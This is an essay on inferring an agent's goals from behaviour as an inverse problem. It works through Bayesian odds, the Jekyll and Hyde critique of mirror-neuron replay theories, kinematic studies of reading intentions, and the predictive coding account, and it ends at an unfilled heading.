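# Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, and whether top-down prediction solves the inverse problem

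## What it takes to infer a goal from behaviour

Inferring a goal from behaviour means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. It is hard to explain because one movement can serve several goals, and neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists keep meeting this problem when they try to explain the ability or build machines that have it. In *Learning to understand others' actions*, Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010) give the example of someone raising a hand in the street, who may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp.

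Predicting behaviour from a known goal is easy. A man who wants a taxi, and sees one coming, will probably raise his arm. A forward model makes this kind of prediction, taking a goal and a situation and producing the behaviour to expect. An observer across the road who sees the raised arm has to infer the goal. This is an inverse problem, which means working back from observed effects to their causes. Koster-Hale and Saxe (2013), who review how the brain represents other people's minds, compare the task to vision, where the observer also has to infer unseen causes from visible evidence.

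Inverse problems occur throughout science. Oxford Mathematics' *I is for Inverse Problems* mentions working out what a star consists of from the spectrum of its light, and what rock a seismic wave passed through from measurements at the surface. In computer science, the version for goals is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behaviour to compute a numerical measure of what is good for that agent. Forward problems that arise in practice are usually well-posed, meaning that a solution exists, is unique, and changes smoothly when the data change. Inverse problems often fail this test, and with goals the usual failure is that there is more than one solution. Similarly, 3 and −3 both give 9 when squared, so someone who knows only the 9 can't tell which number was squared.

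### The levels of an action

"Movement" and "goal" are loose words, because people can describe the same action at several levels. Researchers on action commonly use four:

- the muscles, meaning the pattern of contractions that drives the limb
- the kinematics, meaning the measurable course of the movement, such as its speed, path and grip width
- the immediate goal, such as getting hold of an apple
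- the further intention, such as eating it

The apple example comes from *Action mirroring and action understanding* (Csibra, 2007). Eating an apple requires bringing it to the mouth, which requires grasping it, which requires a certain approach and grip, and so on down to single muscles. Each step has alternatives. For example, the eater could use a fork or lower his mouth to the apple. One goal therefore has many possible means, but this causes little difficulty for an observer, who can see which means the eater chose.

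Inferring goals from behaviour is difficult because one means can serve many ends. There is ambiguity even at the level of joint movements. *What's Next*, a paper on planning a robot's actions, points out that a limb has more joints than the task strictly needs, so the position of the hand doesn't fix the angles of the joints behind it. At higher levels, a hand moving towards an apple may be about to grasp it or push it aside, and a grasp may serve eating the apple or putting it in a bag. Even eating the apple could be motivated by hunger or by politeness to the host. An observer who resolves the ambiguity at one level faces it again at the next, with only the kinematics to go on. Csibra holds that an infinite number of intentions could lie behind any particular action, though two are enough to make the goal ambiguous.

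### Ties and long searches

Inferring a goal from behaviour faces two separate problems. The first is under-determination, where two or more goals fit all the available evidence equally well. The second is intractability, where the computation needed to find the best goal grows too fast for anyone to carry it out.

The literature on action sometimes calls goal inference intractable when it means that behaviour doesn't determine the goal. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015), in *Intentions in the brain*, consider Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde making the same movement with a scalpel for opposite reasons, and say that on the usual assumptions an "intractable nonspecificity" problem arises. The problem isn't intractable in the computational sense, because comparing two candidate intentions with one movement takes little computation. The difficulty is that both intentions fit the movement equally well.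 Csibra confuses the two problems in a similar way when he moves from the infinity of possible intentions to the remark that inverse problems have no analytical solution and need statistical estimation. A statistical estimate can rank the candidates, but it can't separate two that fit equally well. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, more accurately call goal inference "highly underconstrained".

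Each difficulty can occur without the other. If the taxi and the wasp are the only candidate explanations for the raised arm, the goal is under-determined, but the computation is trivial. The reverse happens when a man shields a keypad with his body, types a twelve-digit code and opens a safe, and an observer tries to infer which code he meant to type. Only one code opens the safe, and the observer may test as many as he likes, so the evidence fixes the answer. But there are a trillion possible codes, and trying them all at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. Each extra digit would multiply that time by ten.

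The human body gives some idea of how large such searches get. Wolpert, Doya and Kawato (2003), in *A unifying computational framework for motor control and social interaction*, count about 600 muscles in it. Even if each muscle could only be on or off, there would be 2^600 patterns of activation, more than the number of atoms in the known universe. They conclude that the brain can't plausibly represent all these patterns and must find simplifying rules.

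It matters which difficulty an observer faces because the solutions differ. The man at the safe has already supplied all the evidence an observer needs, so a faster computer would help. It would not help with the raised arm, where the observer needs more evidence, such as a taxi pulling up.

### Bayes' rule and the tie that stays a tie

Most recent accounts of goal inference rest on Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. Csibra writes it out for goals and actions, and Proietti, Pezzulo and Tessari (2023), in *An active inference model of hierarchical action understanding, learning and imitation*, do the same for goals and movements:

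P(goal | movement) = P(movement | goal) × P(goal) / P(movement)

P(goal) is the prior probability, or how likely the goal was before anyone saw the movement. P(movement | goal) is the likelihood, or how probable the movement is if the agent has that goal. The likelihood is what a forward model supplies. Now write the equation once for the taxi and once for the wasp, and divide the first by the second. P(movement) stands in both and cancels, which leaves the odds form:

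P(taxi | arm) / P(wasp | arm) = [P(taxi) / P(wasp)] × [P(arm | taxi) / P(arm | wasp)]

In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. To calculate P(movement), an observer would have to consider every goal that might have raised that arm. Because P(movement) cancels in the odds form, he can compare two goals and ignore the rest.

Suppose an observer sees someone raise an arm on a busy kerb, where the prior odds are 20 to 1 that the person wants a taxi rather than to fend off a wasp. If people raise an arm with probability 0.9 in either case, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the posterior odds are still 20 to 1. At a picnic, the prior odds might be 1 to 20, and the same movement would leave them unchanged too. The observer reaches opposite conclusions in the two places only because the prior odds differ.

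If two goals predict a behaviour equally well, observing it leaves their relative odds unchanged. Repeated observation doesn't help, because each observation multiplies the odds by 1. So if an observer still thinks one of the two is more likely, that preference comes from what he believed beforehand. The behaviour can still favour both goals over a third that predicts it less well. A raised arm, for example, is evidence against the theory that a man is tying his shoelaces.

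The odds change when the behaviour is more likely under one goal than the other. Say the man on the kerb holds his arm still for three seconds. If people do that with probability 0.8 when they want a taxi and 0.04 when they are dealing with a wasp, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the odds that he wants a taxi rise from 20:1 to 400:1.

Proietti and colleagues ran a computer simulation in which both situations occur in sequence. A simulated learner watches a schematic tennis teacher who has six possible shots, each a unique sequence of four body configurations. The teacher plays a right smash. One version of the learner starts with no expectations, and the other is set up to expect a left forehand. At the third step, the unbiased learner gives the two shots equal probability, while the misled learner strongly favours the forehand. The next configuration belongs to the smash but not the forehand,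 and both learners identify the smash, the misled one a little later. With only six shots and a unique sequence for each, the simulation involved no long search or lasting tie. But it shows how prior probabilities determine the inference while the evidence fits two goals equally well, and lose their influence once the evidence favours one.

Behaviour fits two goals equally well less often than the textbook cases suggest. *The visible face of intention* (Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues, 2014) collects experiments in which the purpose of a grasp affects how the grasp is made. For instance, when people took hold of a bottle to pour from it, they extended their middle and ring fingers more than when they meant to move, throw or pass it. In another experiment, people who watched only the reach towards an object, up to the moment of contact, could still judge whether the person reaching meant to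 cooperate, compete or act alone. The experimenters had picked clips that were representative of each intention, so an ordinary onlooker may do worse. Still, the assumption that different goals produce the same movement is partly an idealisation. Even a likelihood ratio of 1.2 gives an observer some reason to favour one goal, provided that the observer can detect the difference in movement and knows what it means.

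That last condition is demanding because observers have to estimate the likelihoods. Csibra lists three ways to do this. Observers can rely on experience of which actions have gone with which outcomes. They can use their own motor system to simulate what they would do if they had the goal, though this works only for goals they know and bodies like their own. Or they can assume that agents reach their goals efficiently, and treat an action as more likely under a goal the more efficiently it achieves that goal. These methods can give different likelihoods, and so lead to different inferred goals.

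### Starting from a guess

Bottom-up inference goes from the details of the movement to the goal. In top-down prediction, the observer starts with hypotheses about the goal, predicts the behaviour each would produce, and keeps the one that best matches what they see.

Wolpert and colleagues illustrate the top-down method with a person lifting a teapot that is either full or empty. The example concerns the person's own movement, and the brain has to infer the pot's weight rather than a goal. As the arm begins to lift, the brain runs two forward models on the same motor command. The model for an empty pot predicts that it will lift off early and rise high, and the model for a full pot predicts that it will lift off later and rise less. The pot lifts off early, so "empty" gets a high likelihood and "full" a low one. Wolpert and colleagues describe each predictor as a hypothesis tester and suggest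 that people may understand one another by similar means.

Top-down prediction works for the teapot because there are only two hypotheses, both are available from the start, and they predict different things. For the raised arm, there are also two hypotheses from the start, but "he wants a taxi" and "he is after a wasp" predict the same movement. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, whether the observer reasons from goal to movement or from movement to goal. The top-down method does offer an obvious place for context. Press and colleagues let a taxi, a wasp or a facial expression set the observer's prior expectation, which then decides between the goals. This is a sensible way to reach a verdict, but it relies on additional evidence, and a bottom-up method could also take the taxi into account.

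*What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, a review, credits predictive coding with resolving the problem that one action can serve many intentions. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain sends predictions down a hierarchy and uses the errors that come back to correct its hypotheses. Whether the review is right depends a good deal on what "resolving" or "avoiding" the inverse problem means, and it could mean at least three things.

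The most ambitious aim is to identify the agent's one true goal. This is possible only if every rival goal predicts the evidence less well or is ruled out in advance. If the remaining goals predict the evidence equally well, no search method can identify the true one.

A more modest aim is to find a good enough goal quickly. A taxi driver deciding whether to pull over needs to know only that a man wants a taxi, not where he is going. Intractability is the main worry here, and the hard part is finding a short list of plausible guesses without going through all the others. Top-down prediction starts only after the observer has a guess. *The affordance-matching hypothesis* interprets Csibra as saying that the first guess comes from cues in the scene, such as eye gaze and emotional expression. If so, much of the inference happens before prediction begins.

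Or the observer may only want to predict behaviour, without settling the goal at all. Baker and colleagues give the formula. Take each possible goal, work out how probable the new behaviour would be under it, weight that by the probability of the goal given what the agent has done so far, and add up the results:

P(new behaviour | old behaviour) = Σ P(new behaviour | goal) × P(goal | old behaviour)

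The observer's forecast is a weighted sum over all the goals, so he doesn't have to choose one. Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 that the man on the kerb wants a taxi rather than has a wasp bothering him, and that he gets into a car within a minute with probability 0.6 if he wants a taxi and 0.05 if it's a wasp. The forecast is then 20/21 × 0.6 + 1/21 × 0.05, or about 0.57. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every situation the observer will ever meet, how he divides the weight between them doesn't affect his forecasts. If they predict different behaviour in some new situation, his forecast there depends on that division, which is still the one he started with if the old behaviour fitted both goals equally well.

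## One surgical cut made with two different intentions

In a well-known example from the philosophy of action, two goals predict exactly the same behaviour. Dr Jekyll is a renowned surgeon who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients. Mr Hyde is a sadist who makes the same movements on conscious victims. As in Stevenson's story, they are one man. The philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod introduced the example in *The motor theory of social cognition* (2005). *What do mirror neurons contribute to human social cognition?* (Jacob, 2008) retells it with the victim paralysed, so that no struggle reveals that the man is Hyde. He applies his scalpel to the same part of the body both times, but as Jekyll he intends to make the patient better, and as Hyde he intends to enjoy the victim's pain.

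### Understanding by replay

Jacob and Jeannerod argued against a theory of how people understand each other. Neuroscientists had discovered mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. In 1998 Vittorio Gallese, one of the discoverers, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that these cells might underlie the ability to work out what other people think and want. On this theory, seeing a movement triggers the same motor activity in the observer's brain that produces the movement in the agent. The observer replays the movement without making it, and so comes to know what the agent intends. Gallese and colleagues later called this a "direct experiential grasp" of other minds.

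Jekyll and Hyde are a counterexample. Premise by premise, the argument goes like this:

1. The observer's replay copies the movement she sees, and has nothing else to work from.
2. Jekyll and Hyde make the same movement.
3. So her replay is the same whichever of them she is watching.
4. Jekyll and Hyde have different intentions.
5. So her replay can't tell her which of the two intentions the man has.

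The likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the taxi and the wasp. The argument applies to replay, top-down prediction and any other method whose only input is the movement. An observer who notices that the patient is asleep can tell the two men apart, but she doesn't need replay to notice that.

Jacob and Jeannerod conclude that replay is not sufficient for understanding other minds, and argue that it isn't necessary either. Adults watching moving circles and triangles readily describe them as chasing or comforting one another. In another experiment, twelve-month-olds saw one shape apparently help a circle up a slope and another hinder it, and they preferred the helper. The infants are unlikely to have done this by replaying a triangle's motion in their own motor systems. Goldman himself accepts that replay isn't sufficient, though for a different reason. An observer needs the concept of an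 intention to attribute one to someone, and copying a movement doesn't supply that concept.

### Intentions inside intentions

Jacob explains that replay fails because an agent usually has several intentions at once, one nested inside another. Suppose a woman wants to read and the room is dark. She forms the prior intention to turn on the light, which comes from her desire to read and her belief that she needs light to do it. She then forms the motor intention to press the switch with her right index finger, which guides the movement although she is hardly aware of it. If the light had already been on, the same press would have served the opposite prior intention, to turn it off. An observer who replayed the press might discover the motor intention, but it is compatible with both prior intentions, so the observer could not tell which one the woman had without other information, such as whether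 the lamp was on.

Jacob uses "social intention" for an intention to affect someone else's behaviour, often by changing what is in that person's mind. He counts both Jekyll's wish to heal and Hyde's wish to hurt as social intentions. A communicative intention is a social intention to inform someone of something by getting them to recognise that very intention. For example, Jill points at her watch at a party to tell Bill that she would like to leave, and he will learn this only if he recognises what she is trying to tell him. But she could use the same gesture to tell him that her watch is wrong, so Bill can't work out which she means just by replaying the movement of her finger.

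Critics of the argument have concentrated on the premise that a surgeon and a sadist pick up a scalpel in the same way. This is less obvious than the claim that a finger presses a switch in the same way whether it is turning the light on or off, which is easy to accept.

### Whether the movements are the same

Jacob and Jeannerod imagine Dr Watson watching the man reach for the scalpel, and doubt that he could tell Jekyll from Hyde by the movement, as Becchio, Manera and colleagues (2012) recount in *Grasping intentions*. Becchio and colleagues think he could. A thought experiment can only stipulate that the two movements are identical, so researchers have measured whether people with different intentions actually move identically. They usually keep the object and the setting constant, vary what the person means to do next, and record the reach. Ansuini and colleagues, in *The visible face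 of intention*, trace this work to an experiment in which people grasped a disk either to fit it carefully or to throw it. They spent longer slowing down when they were going to fit it. In *Intentions in the brain*, Ansuini and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people placed their thumb and index finger higher on a bottle when they meant to pour from it than when they meant to lift it.

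The likely reason is that people plan a sequence of movements as a whole. For instance, they accept an awkward grip at the start if it leaves the arm comfortable at the end. The early part of an action can therefore carry information about the later part.

In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016), Cavallo, Koul and colleagues measured how much information a reaching movement carries about the intention behind it. They asked 17 people to reach for a bottle, either to pour water into a small glass or to drink from the bottle, while nine infrared cameras tracked 20 markers on the hand. The researchers calculated 16 features, such as wrist height and grip width, at ten points in each reach, and ignored everything after the bottle left the table. A statistical classifier using these features identified the right intention for 92.3% of the movements, compared with 50% for guessing.

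Cavallo and colleagues then showed videos of the reaches to three new groups of people, stopping each video when the fingers touched the bottle. The first group saw the 100 reaches that were most typical of their intention. The second saw 256 reaches, typical or not. The third saw 100 reaches that the researchers expected to be easy to read, based on a model of the first group's choices.

Manera and colleagues ran a similar test, which Becchio and colleagues describe. Observers watched either ordinary video or a few moving points of light that marked a person's joints, and judged whether the person was grasping an object to cooperate, to compete or to act alone. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, 20 observers again chose between pouring and drinking. For a more natural scene, like the view across a dinner table, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius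 (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, filmed four actors picking up cups either to drink from them or to put them somewhere else. The video showed each actor's whole upper body, but a hat hid the eyes.

The table shows how well the observers did. One result is an area under the curve, which here means the probability that an observer rates a randomly chosen drinking reach as more drink-like than a randomly chosen pouring reach.

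| Source | What the observers saw | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavallo and colleagues, first group | 100 typical reaches | area under the curve 0.608 | 0.5 |
| Cavallo and colleagues, second group | 256 reaches, typical or not | 51.9% correct | 50% |
| Cavallo and colleagues, third group | 100 reaches picked as readable | 67.7% correct | 50% |
| *Action Observation Areas* | reaches to drink or pour | 74% correct for drinking, 73% for pouring | 50% |
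| Becchio and colleagues, on Manera's experiment | grasps to cooperate, compete or act alone | 76% correct on video, 72% with points of light | 50%, as a two-way choice |
| Rutkowska and colleagues, first experiment | cups grasped to drink or place | median 50.8% correct | 50% |
| Rutkowska and colleagues, second experiment | the same reaches, online | mean 46.9% correct | 50% |

Cavallo's observers beat chance only on reaches that the researchers had selected. A second group, who saw the full range of movements, did no better than chance. In an earlier experiment by Naish and colleagues, observers couldn't tell whether someone was going to eat an object or put it down until they had seen part of what followed the grasp. Ansuini and colleagues objected that the reaches in those videos might not have differed. That objection doesn't apply to Cavallo's second group, because the classifier shows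 that the reaches they saw did differ.

Rutkowska and colleagues didn't measure the kinematics, so they can't say whether their observers missed the information or had none to find. In their preregistered second experiment, the average score was about three standard errors below 50%, but they tested only for scores above chance. If the shortfall is real, the observers noticed some difference between the reaches and misread it. The shortfall could also come from a few misleading clips, since everyone saw the same 64. In the first experiment, they also recorded activity in the muscle that opens the mouth, to see whether observers replayed the act of drinking. They found no sign of this during the reach, but they also found none when the actor drank, so the measurement may not have been sensitive enough.

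### Information in the movement and information in use

The gap between the classifier and the observers isn't very surprising. The classifier learned from labelled examples with exact measurements, while the observers watched a short video from the side and never found out whether they were right. A later paper, *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, uses one model to estimate the information an ideal observer could extract from a reach, and another to estimate how each person used it. The second model infers from a person's choices which features she relies on and how much weight she gives them. In that experiment, which again used pouring and drinking, people picked up most of the available information but not all of it.

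*Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* reports a competitive test in which a player could take one of three actions. A classifier identified the intended action from the opponent's movements 47.6% of the time, against a chance level of 33.3%. The opponent's movements were as informative in rounds the player lost as in rounds the player won, and the difference was how well the player read them. In *Doing It Your Way*, how easily observers could judge an intention also depended on the agent's individual style of movement.

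A classifier that is right 92.3% of the time, and errs equally in both directions, gives a likelihood ratio of 0.923/0.077, or about 12. For observers who are right 67.7% of the time the ratio is about 2.1, and at 51.9% it is about 1.1. Cavallo's second group therefore faced nearly the tie that the Jekyll and Hyde argument assumes, even though the movements differed.

Even specialists can disagree about what a difference in movement means. Becchio and colleagues report that people opened their fingers less widely when they grasped an object to pass it to a partner than when they grasped it to move it. In *Intentions in the brain*, Ansuini and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment but give the opposite result.

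### Different next steps and different reasons

Pouring from a bottle and drinking from it are different actions, but Jekyll and Hyde make the same cut with the scalpel, with different intentions. If a reach varies because people are preparing for their next movement, an observer might be able to tell from it what someone will do next, but not why.

Lewkowicz, Delevoye-Turrell and colleagues (2013), in *Reading motor intention through mental imagery*, recorded one person playing a game in which two players race to grab a small wooden dowel. Before each race, the player put the dowel on a spot marked "Play". After the race, the player put it on "Me" if they had won the point or on "You" if they had lost. The reach for the dowel was fastest for "Me", with a peak speed of 893 millimetres per second against 796 for "Play" and 820 for "You". It took the least time for "You", at 402 milliseconds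 against about 480 for the other two. Twenty-six observers, who saw only the hand and the dowel up to just before contact, identified where the dowel would go more often than chance.

An artificial neural network could also classify the movements from the first 500 milliseconds. It had no motor system, so its success supports Jacob and Jeannerod's view that replay isn't necessary. The experiment is weaker evidence about social intentions, because "Play", "Me" and "You" were three different places on the table. The reach may have varied with where the dowel was going, regardless of who had won the point.

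Jacob made a similar objection to an experiment by Becchio and colleagues. People picked up an egg-shaped object and put it either in a hollow base or in a partner's open hand, and they moved more slowly and along a more curved path when it was going to the partner. But a hand is a more complicated place to put something than a base, and that alone can change a movement. *Perceiving what you intend to do from what you do* (Quesque and Coello, 2015) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. A participant moved a dowel to the centre of a table, knowing whether she or her partner would then have to move it quickly to one side. The first movement had the same starting point and target in both cases. When the partner was going next, participants started later, took longer and lifted the dowel higher. In a follow-up, they lifted it higher still if the partner sat five centimetres above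 them.

Lewkowicz, Quesque and others later showed people videos of the first movement, with only the arm visible, and the viewers could tell whether the actor was preparing the dowel for herself or for the partner. This is the best evidence against the claim that movements can't reveal social intentions. But the actor's next movement still wasn't quite the same in the two cases. When the next turn was hers, she had to prepare to move at more than 80% of her top speed, which may have made her first movement faster. Jekyll and Hyde both go on to make the same incision, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by the effect of a different next movement. Hyde's excitement might distinguish them, though none of these experiments tested anything like it.

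The evidence on communicative intentions doesn't yet bear on Jacob's example. Becchio and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sent words to a partner in code by lifting a green and a blue sphere in a particular order. These people reached for the spheres more carefully than people who simply lifted them. An observer might use this difference to tell that someone is communicating. But Bill needs to know whether Jill wants to leave or thinks her watch is wrong, and she is communicating in either case.

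### How much of the argument survives

Becchio and colleagues found that different intentions often produce different movements on average, which refutes the view that movement never carries information about intention. They go too far in saying their findings contradict the assumption that the same movement can serve different prior intentions, because individual movements can still coincide. In Lewkowicz's recordings, the three kinds of reach overlapped by about 30% in speed and duration, though other features might separate some of the overlapping cases. Jacob says only that the man "may well" perform the same sequence twice. One such pair is enough to show that replay can't always recover the intention, but not that replay, or any other use of the movement, is uninformative in ordinary life.

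The observers in these experiments also had an easier task than Watson, because they chose between two or three intentions that the researchers had named. Watson has no such list, and coming up with the candidates is a separate problem. A classifier trained on pouring and drinking will label every reach as one or the other, even if the person means to throw the bottle. Success may also depend on which intentions are offered as options. In *Doing It Your Way*, the researchers repeated their test with placing instead of drinking, in case one style of movement was hard to read only when the choice was between pouring and drinking.

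Ansuini and colleagues go further in *Intentions in the brain* and suggest that observers rely on movement rather than context. They say Watson would recognise Hyde from his reach even in an operating theatre. The figures from the bottle experiments make this hard to believe. Suppose the prior odds that a man with a scalpel in an operating theatre is a healer rather than a sadist are 10,000 to 1. Suppose also that reaching for a scalpel reveals intentions as well as reaching for a bottle does, and that Watson is as accurate as the classifier. A sadist is then 12 times as likely as a healer to make a reach that looks like Hyde's, which still leaves odds of more than 800 to 1 that the man is a healer. If Watson is only as accurate as Cavallo's third group, the odds are almost 4,800 to 1. In both cases, he would learn more about the man's intention by checking whether the patient is asleep.

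## A hand grasping food and the predictive coding proposal

A theory of how brains infer intentions therefore has to explain how observers use clues such as a sleeping patient. The replay theory did little to explain this. It drew on mirror neurons, which neuroscientists discovered in area F5 of the macaque monkey's premotor cortex, a region that prepares movements. They later found mirror neurons in the inferior parietal lobule, further back in the brain. Across eleven studies, about a third of the recorded F5 neurons were mirror neurons, according to *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*. The share ranged from under 10% to almost 50%, probably because later teams selected cells with suitable motor properties before testing what they responded to.

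Experiments on hidden grasps, on food and on teacups showed that the activity of these cells depends on the scene and on what the observer knows about it, as well as on the movement. The cells had at first seemed to respond to the movement alone.

### A grasp behind a screen

In an experiment by Umiltà and colleagues (2001), a monkey watched an experimenter reach for an object while a screen hid the end of the reach, so the monkey never saw the hand grasp it. Even so, 19 of the 37 mirror neurons fired. Csibra points out that the same visible movement produced no response when the monkey knew there was no food behind the screen. The monkey saw the same movement in both cases, so the difference must have come from what it had learned beforehand.

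Fogassi and colleagues (2005) tested whether mirror neurons respond differently depending on what a grasp is for. They trained monkeys to pick up an object and either eat it or put it in a container, and recorded from the inferior parietal lobule. As Jacob explains, the container stood either beside the object or beside the monkey's mouth, so the monkey sometimes bent its arm to place the object much as it did to eat. Of the neurons that fired while the monkey grasped, 65% fired differently depending on whether it would then eat the object or place it. The neurons that fired more for placing did so wherever the container stood.

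The monkeys then watched an experimenter perform the same two actions. About two thirds of the mirror neurons responded more to one kind of grasp than to the other, and 84% had the same preference when the monkey watched as when it acted. The monkey's two clues to what the experimenter would do were whether the object was food and whether a container was present.

Cells that favoured eating were much more common than cells that favoured placing. The figures in *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, averaged over two papers with this design, are 53% and 17%, with no difference in the remaining 30%. Reward may explain part of the imbalance. In a separate experiment in F5, Caggiano and colleagues found that 40 of 87 mirror neurons responded more when the experimenter grasped an object associated with a reward, and only 11 responded more when the object brought none. A monkey may care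 more about food on its way to a mouth, but this wouldn't easily explain the cells that preferred placing.

### A mug before and after tea

Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005), in *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, ran a similar test on 23 people. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in the blood. The participants watched three kinds of clip:

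- a hand grasping a mug against an empty background
- a table laid for tea, or the same table after tea, with no hand in view
- a hand grasping the mug on one of the two tables

Before tea, the grasp suggested that someone was about to drink, and after tea that someone was clearing up. On both tables, the hand held the mug by the handle in half the clips and round the body in the other half, so the grip gave no clue to the purpose.

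A region of the right inferior frontal cortex, where earlier studies had found mirror activity, responded more to the grasp on a table than to the grasp or the table alone. It also responded more when the scene suggested drinking than when it suggested clearing up (p < 0.003). Without the hand, the two tables produced no reliable difference (p > 0.19). Iacoboni and colleagues conclude that this region helps people understand why someone is acting as well as what they are doing.

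The data don't support their statement that the two tables produced an identical response. A p value above 0.19 means only that the experiment didn't detect a difference. Jacob's more basic objection is that participants may have worked out the intention from the teapot and the crumbs, and the activity in the frontal region may have resulted from that. He also notes that the region responded more strongly to drinking, although participants could name either intention equally well when asked. If the region's activity were the source of their knowledge, one would expect similar activity for both intentions.

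The scanner also can't identify mirror neurons. It records the combined activity of many cells, and the same region contains "canonical" neurons, which fire at the sight of a graspable object. Iacoboni and colleagues reply that both tables held graspable objects, so canonical neurons can't explain the difference in activity between drinking and clearing up. This is reasonable, but it depends on the same comparison between the tables.

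### Direct matching

These findings are hard to reconcile with the direct-matching hypothesis, the neural version of the replay theory. According to this hypothesis, information travels upwards, from the movement's appearance to a motor copy of the movement and then to the goal.

Some good evidence suggests that observers copy movements at a low level. Fadiga and colleagues stimulated people's motor cortex with magnetic pulses and found that watching a hand action made the observer's own muscles more excitable, specifically the muscles used in that action. Blakemore and Frith found that people moved their arms less steadily while watching another person make a different arm movement, but not while watching a robot do so.

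But copying a movement gives an observer no more information than the movement itself contains. Fogassi, Iacoboni and their colleagues tried to make the grasps alike regardless of purpose, but the response still depended on the purpose. The better their controls worked, the less likely it is that copying produced the result.

Csibra argues that the monkeys in Fogassi and colleagues' experiment didn't discover the intention behind a grasp by copying the movement, whether or not grasps with different purposes looked different. Fogassi and colleagues didn't report the kinematics of the grasps the monkeys watched, and Marc Jeannerod suggested to Csibra that grasping to eat might look slightly different from grasping to place. The bottle experiments make this plausible. If Jeannerod is right, the neurons may have responded to a small difference in movement, and the experiment doesn't show that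 they register intentions. If he is wrong, the neurons did respond to the purpose, but the monkeys must have learned it from the food and the container.

Other recordings are also hard to explain as copying:

- Mirror neurons didn't fire when an experimenter pretended to grasp something that wasn't there, although a mimed grasp presumably looks much like a real one.
- After monkeys had spent two months watching people pick up food with sticks, some of their mirror neurons began to respond to the sight, although the monkeys had never learned to use a stick themselves. The same cells fired when the monkeys grasped food by hand.
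- In the first report on these cells, by di Pellegrino and colleagues, 38% responded to one action and helped produce a different one that might sensibly follow or accompany it. For example, a cell might fire when the monkey saw food placed on a table and when it brought food to its own mouth.

Iacoboni and colleagues accept that a strict match can't explain their results. They suggest that the sight of a grasp activates a chain of mirror neurons, some for the grasp and others for what the agent is most likely to do next in that context. As Jacob says, this replaces copying with prediction.

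### Guess, predict, compare, revise

In 2007 James Kilner, Karl Friston and Chris Frith proposed that mirror neurons belong to a system that works by predictive coding. Press and colleagues, who include Kilner, summarise the account. In the operating theatre, it would work like this:

1. The room, the gown and the sleeping patient lead the observer to expect that the man intends to cure someone.
2. From that intention, her brain predicts a more immediate goal, such as getting hold of a scalpel.
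3. From the goal, it predicts the motor commands that would achieve it. Here it uses the observer's own motor system, as if she were going to do the job herself.
4. From the commands, it predicts the kinematics.
5. It compares the predicted kinematics with those she sees. The difference is the prediction error.
6. The error travels back up, and each level adjusts its hypothesis to reduce it. The adjusted hypotheses produce new predictions.
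7. The cycle continues until the total error is as small as the system can make it. The intention that remains at the top is the one the observer infers.

"Prediction" here means working out what effects a cause should have, whether or not those effects have already been observed.

Nothing in this scheme calculates a goal directly from a movement. The brain runs a forward model again and again, and the errors tell it how to change the input. A small numerical example shows how this can work without a formula for the inverse. Suppose an observer sees the number 9, knows that someone squared a number to get it, and guesses that the number was 2. Her forward model predicts 4, so the error is 5. The standard way to reduce a squared error is to change the guess by a small fraction of the error times the slope of the forward model:

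new guess = old guess + 0.02 × (9 − guess²) × (2 × guess)

This takes her from 2 to 2.4, then to about 2.71 and 2.89, and on towards 3, so she finds a square root of 9 without knowing how to take square roots.

If she had begun at −2, the same rule would have taken her to −3. Both answers leave an error of zero, so she can't use the error to tell which one is right. Her starting point determined which one she reached. The procedure needs no inverse formula and may save a lot of computation, but the problem still has two solutions.

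Kilner, Friston and Frith make a similar point about Jekyll and Hyde. When both intentions predict the same movement, they produce equal errors, so the errors can't distinguish between them. They add that the observer's brain also has to explain the surroundings. In an operating theatre, the intention to hurt produces a large error at the level of context and the intention to cure produces a small one, so the system infers the intention to cure. They conclude that the mirror system can infer a unique intention even if two intentions lead to identical movements. This is true only if "the mirror system" includes whatever supplies the context.

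### The operating theatre in numbers

Suppose the context gives a probability of 0.95 that the man means to cure and 0.05 that he means to harm. The odds in favour of curing are 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. The observer sees him make the cut, which is equally probable under either intention. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 19 to 1 and the inference that he means to cure rests entirely on the context.

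Now suppose the way he grips the scalpel has a probability of 0.6 if he means to cure and 0.4 if he means to harm. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so this time the grip raises the odds that he means to cure from 19:1 to 28.5:1, and the probability from 0.95 to about 0.966.

Predictive coding describes the same calculation in terms of error. One way to penalise a hypothesis for error is to take the negative natural logarithm of the probability of what happened under that hypothesis. If measurements scatter around the prediction in a bell curve, this penalty is the squared error divided by twice the variance, plus a constant. A low prior probability adds to the penalty. If the cut has a probability of 0.8 under both intentions, the penalties are as follows.

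| | Cost if he means to cure | Cost if he means to harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.051 | 2.996 | 2.944 |
| Cut | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Grip | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.405 |
| Total | 0.785 | 4.135 | 3.350 |

Minimising error selects the hypothesis with the lower total. The totals differ by 3.35, which gives odds of e^3.35, or 28.5, the same as before. Minimising error is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule. Almost 90% of the difference between the totals comes from the context.

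The movement could outweigh the context if it were informative enough. If the man's grip, his speed, the angle of his wrist and other clues each favoured harm by 1.5 to 1, independently of one another, it would take eight of them to overcome odds of 19 to 1. Looking at the same grip eight times wouldn't count as eight clues, because the observations wouldn't be independent.

As with the taxi, an observer who used no top-down prediction could also take the surroundings into account and reach the same verdict.

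### A simulation of acting and watching

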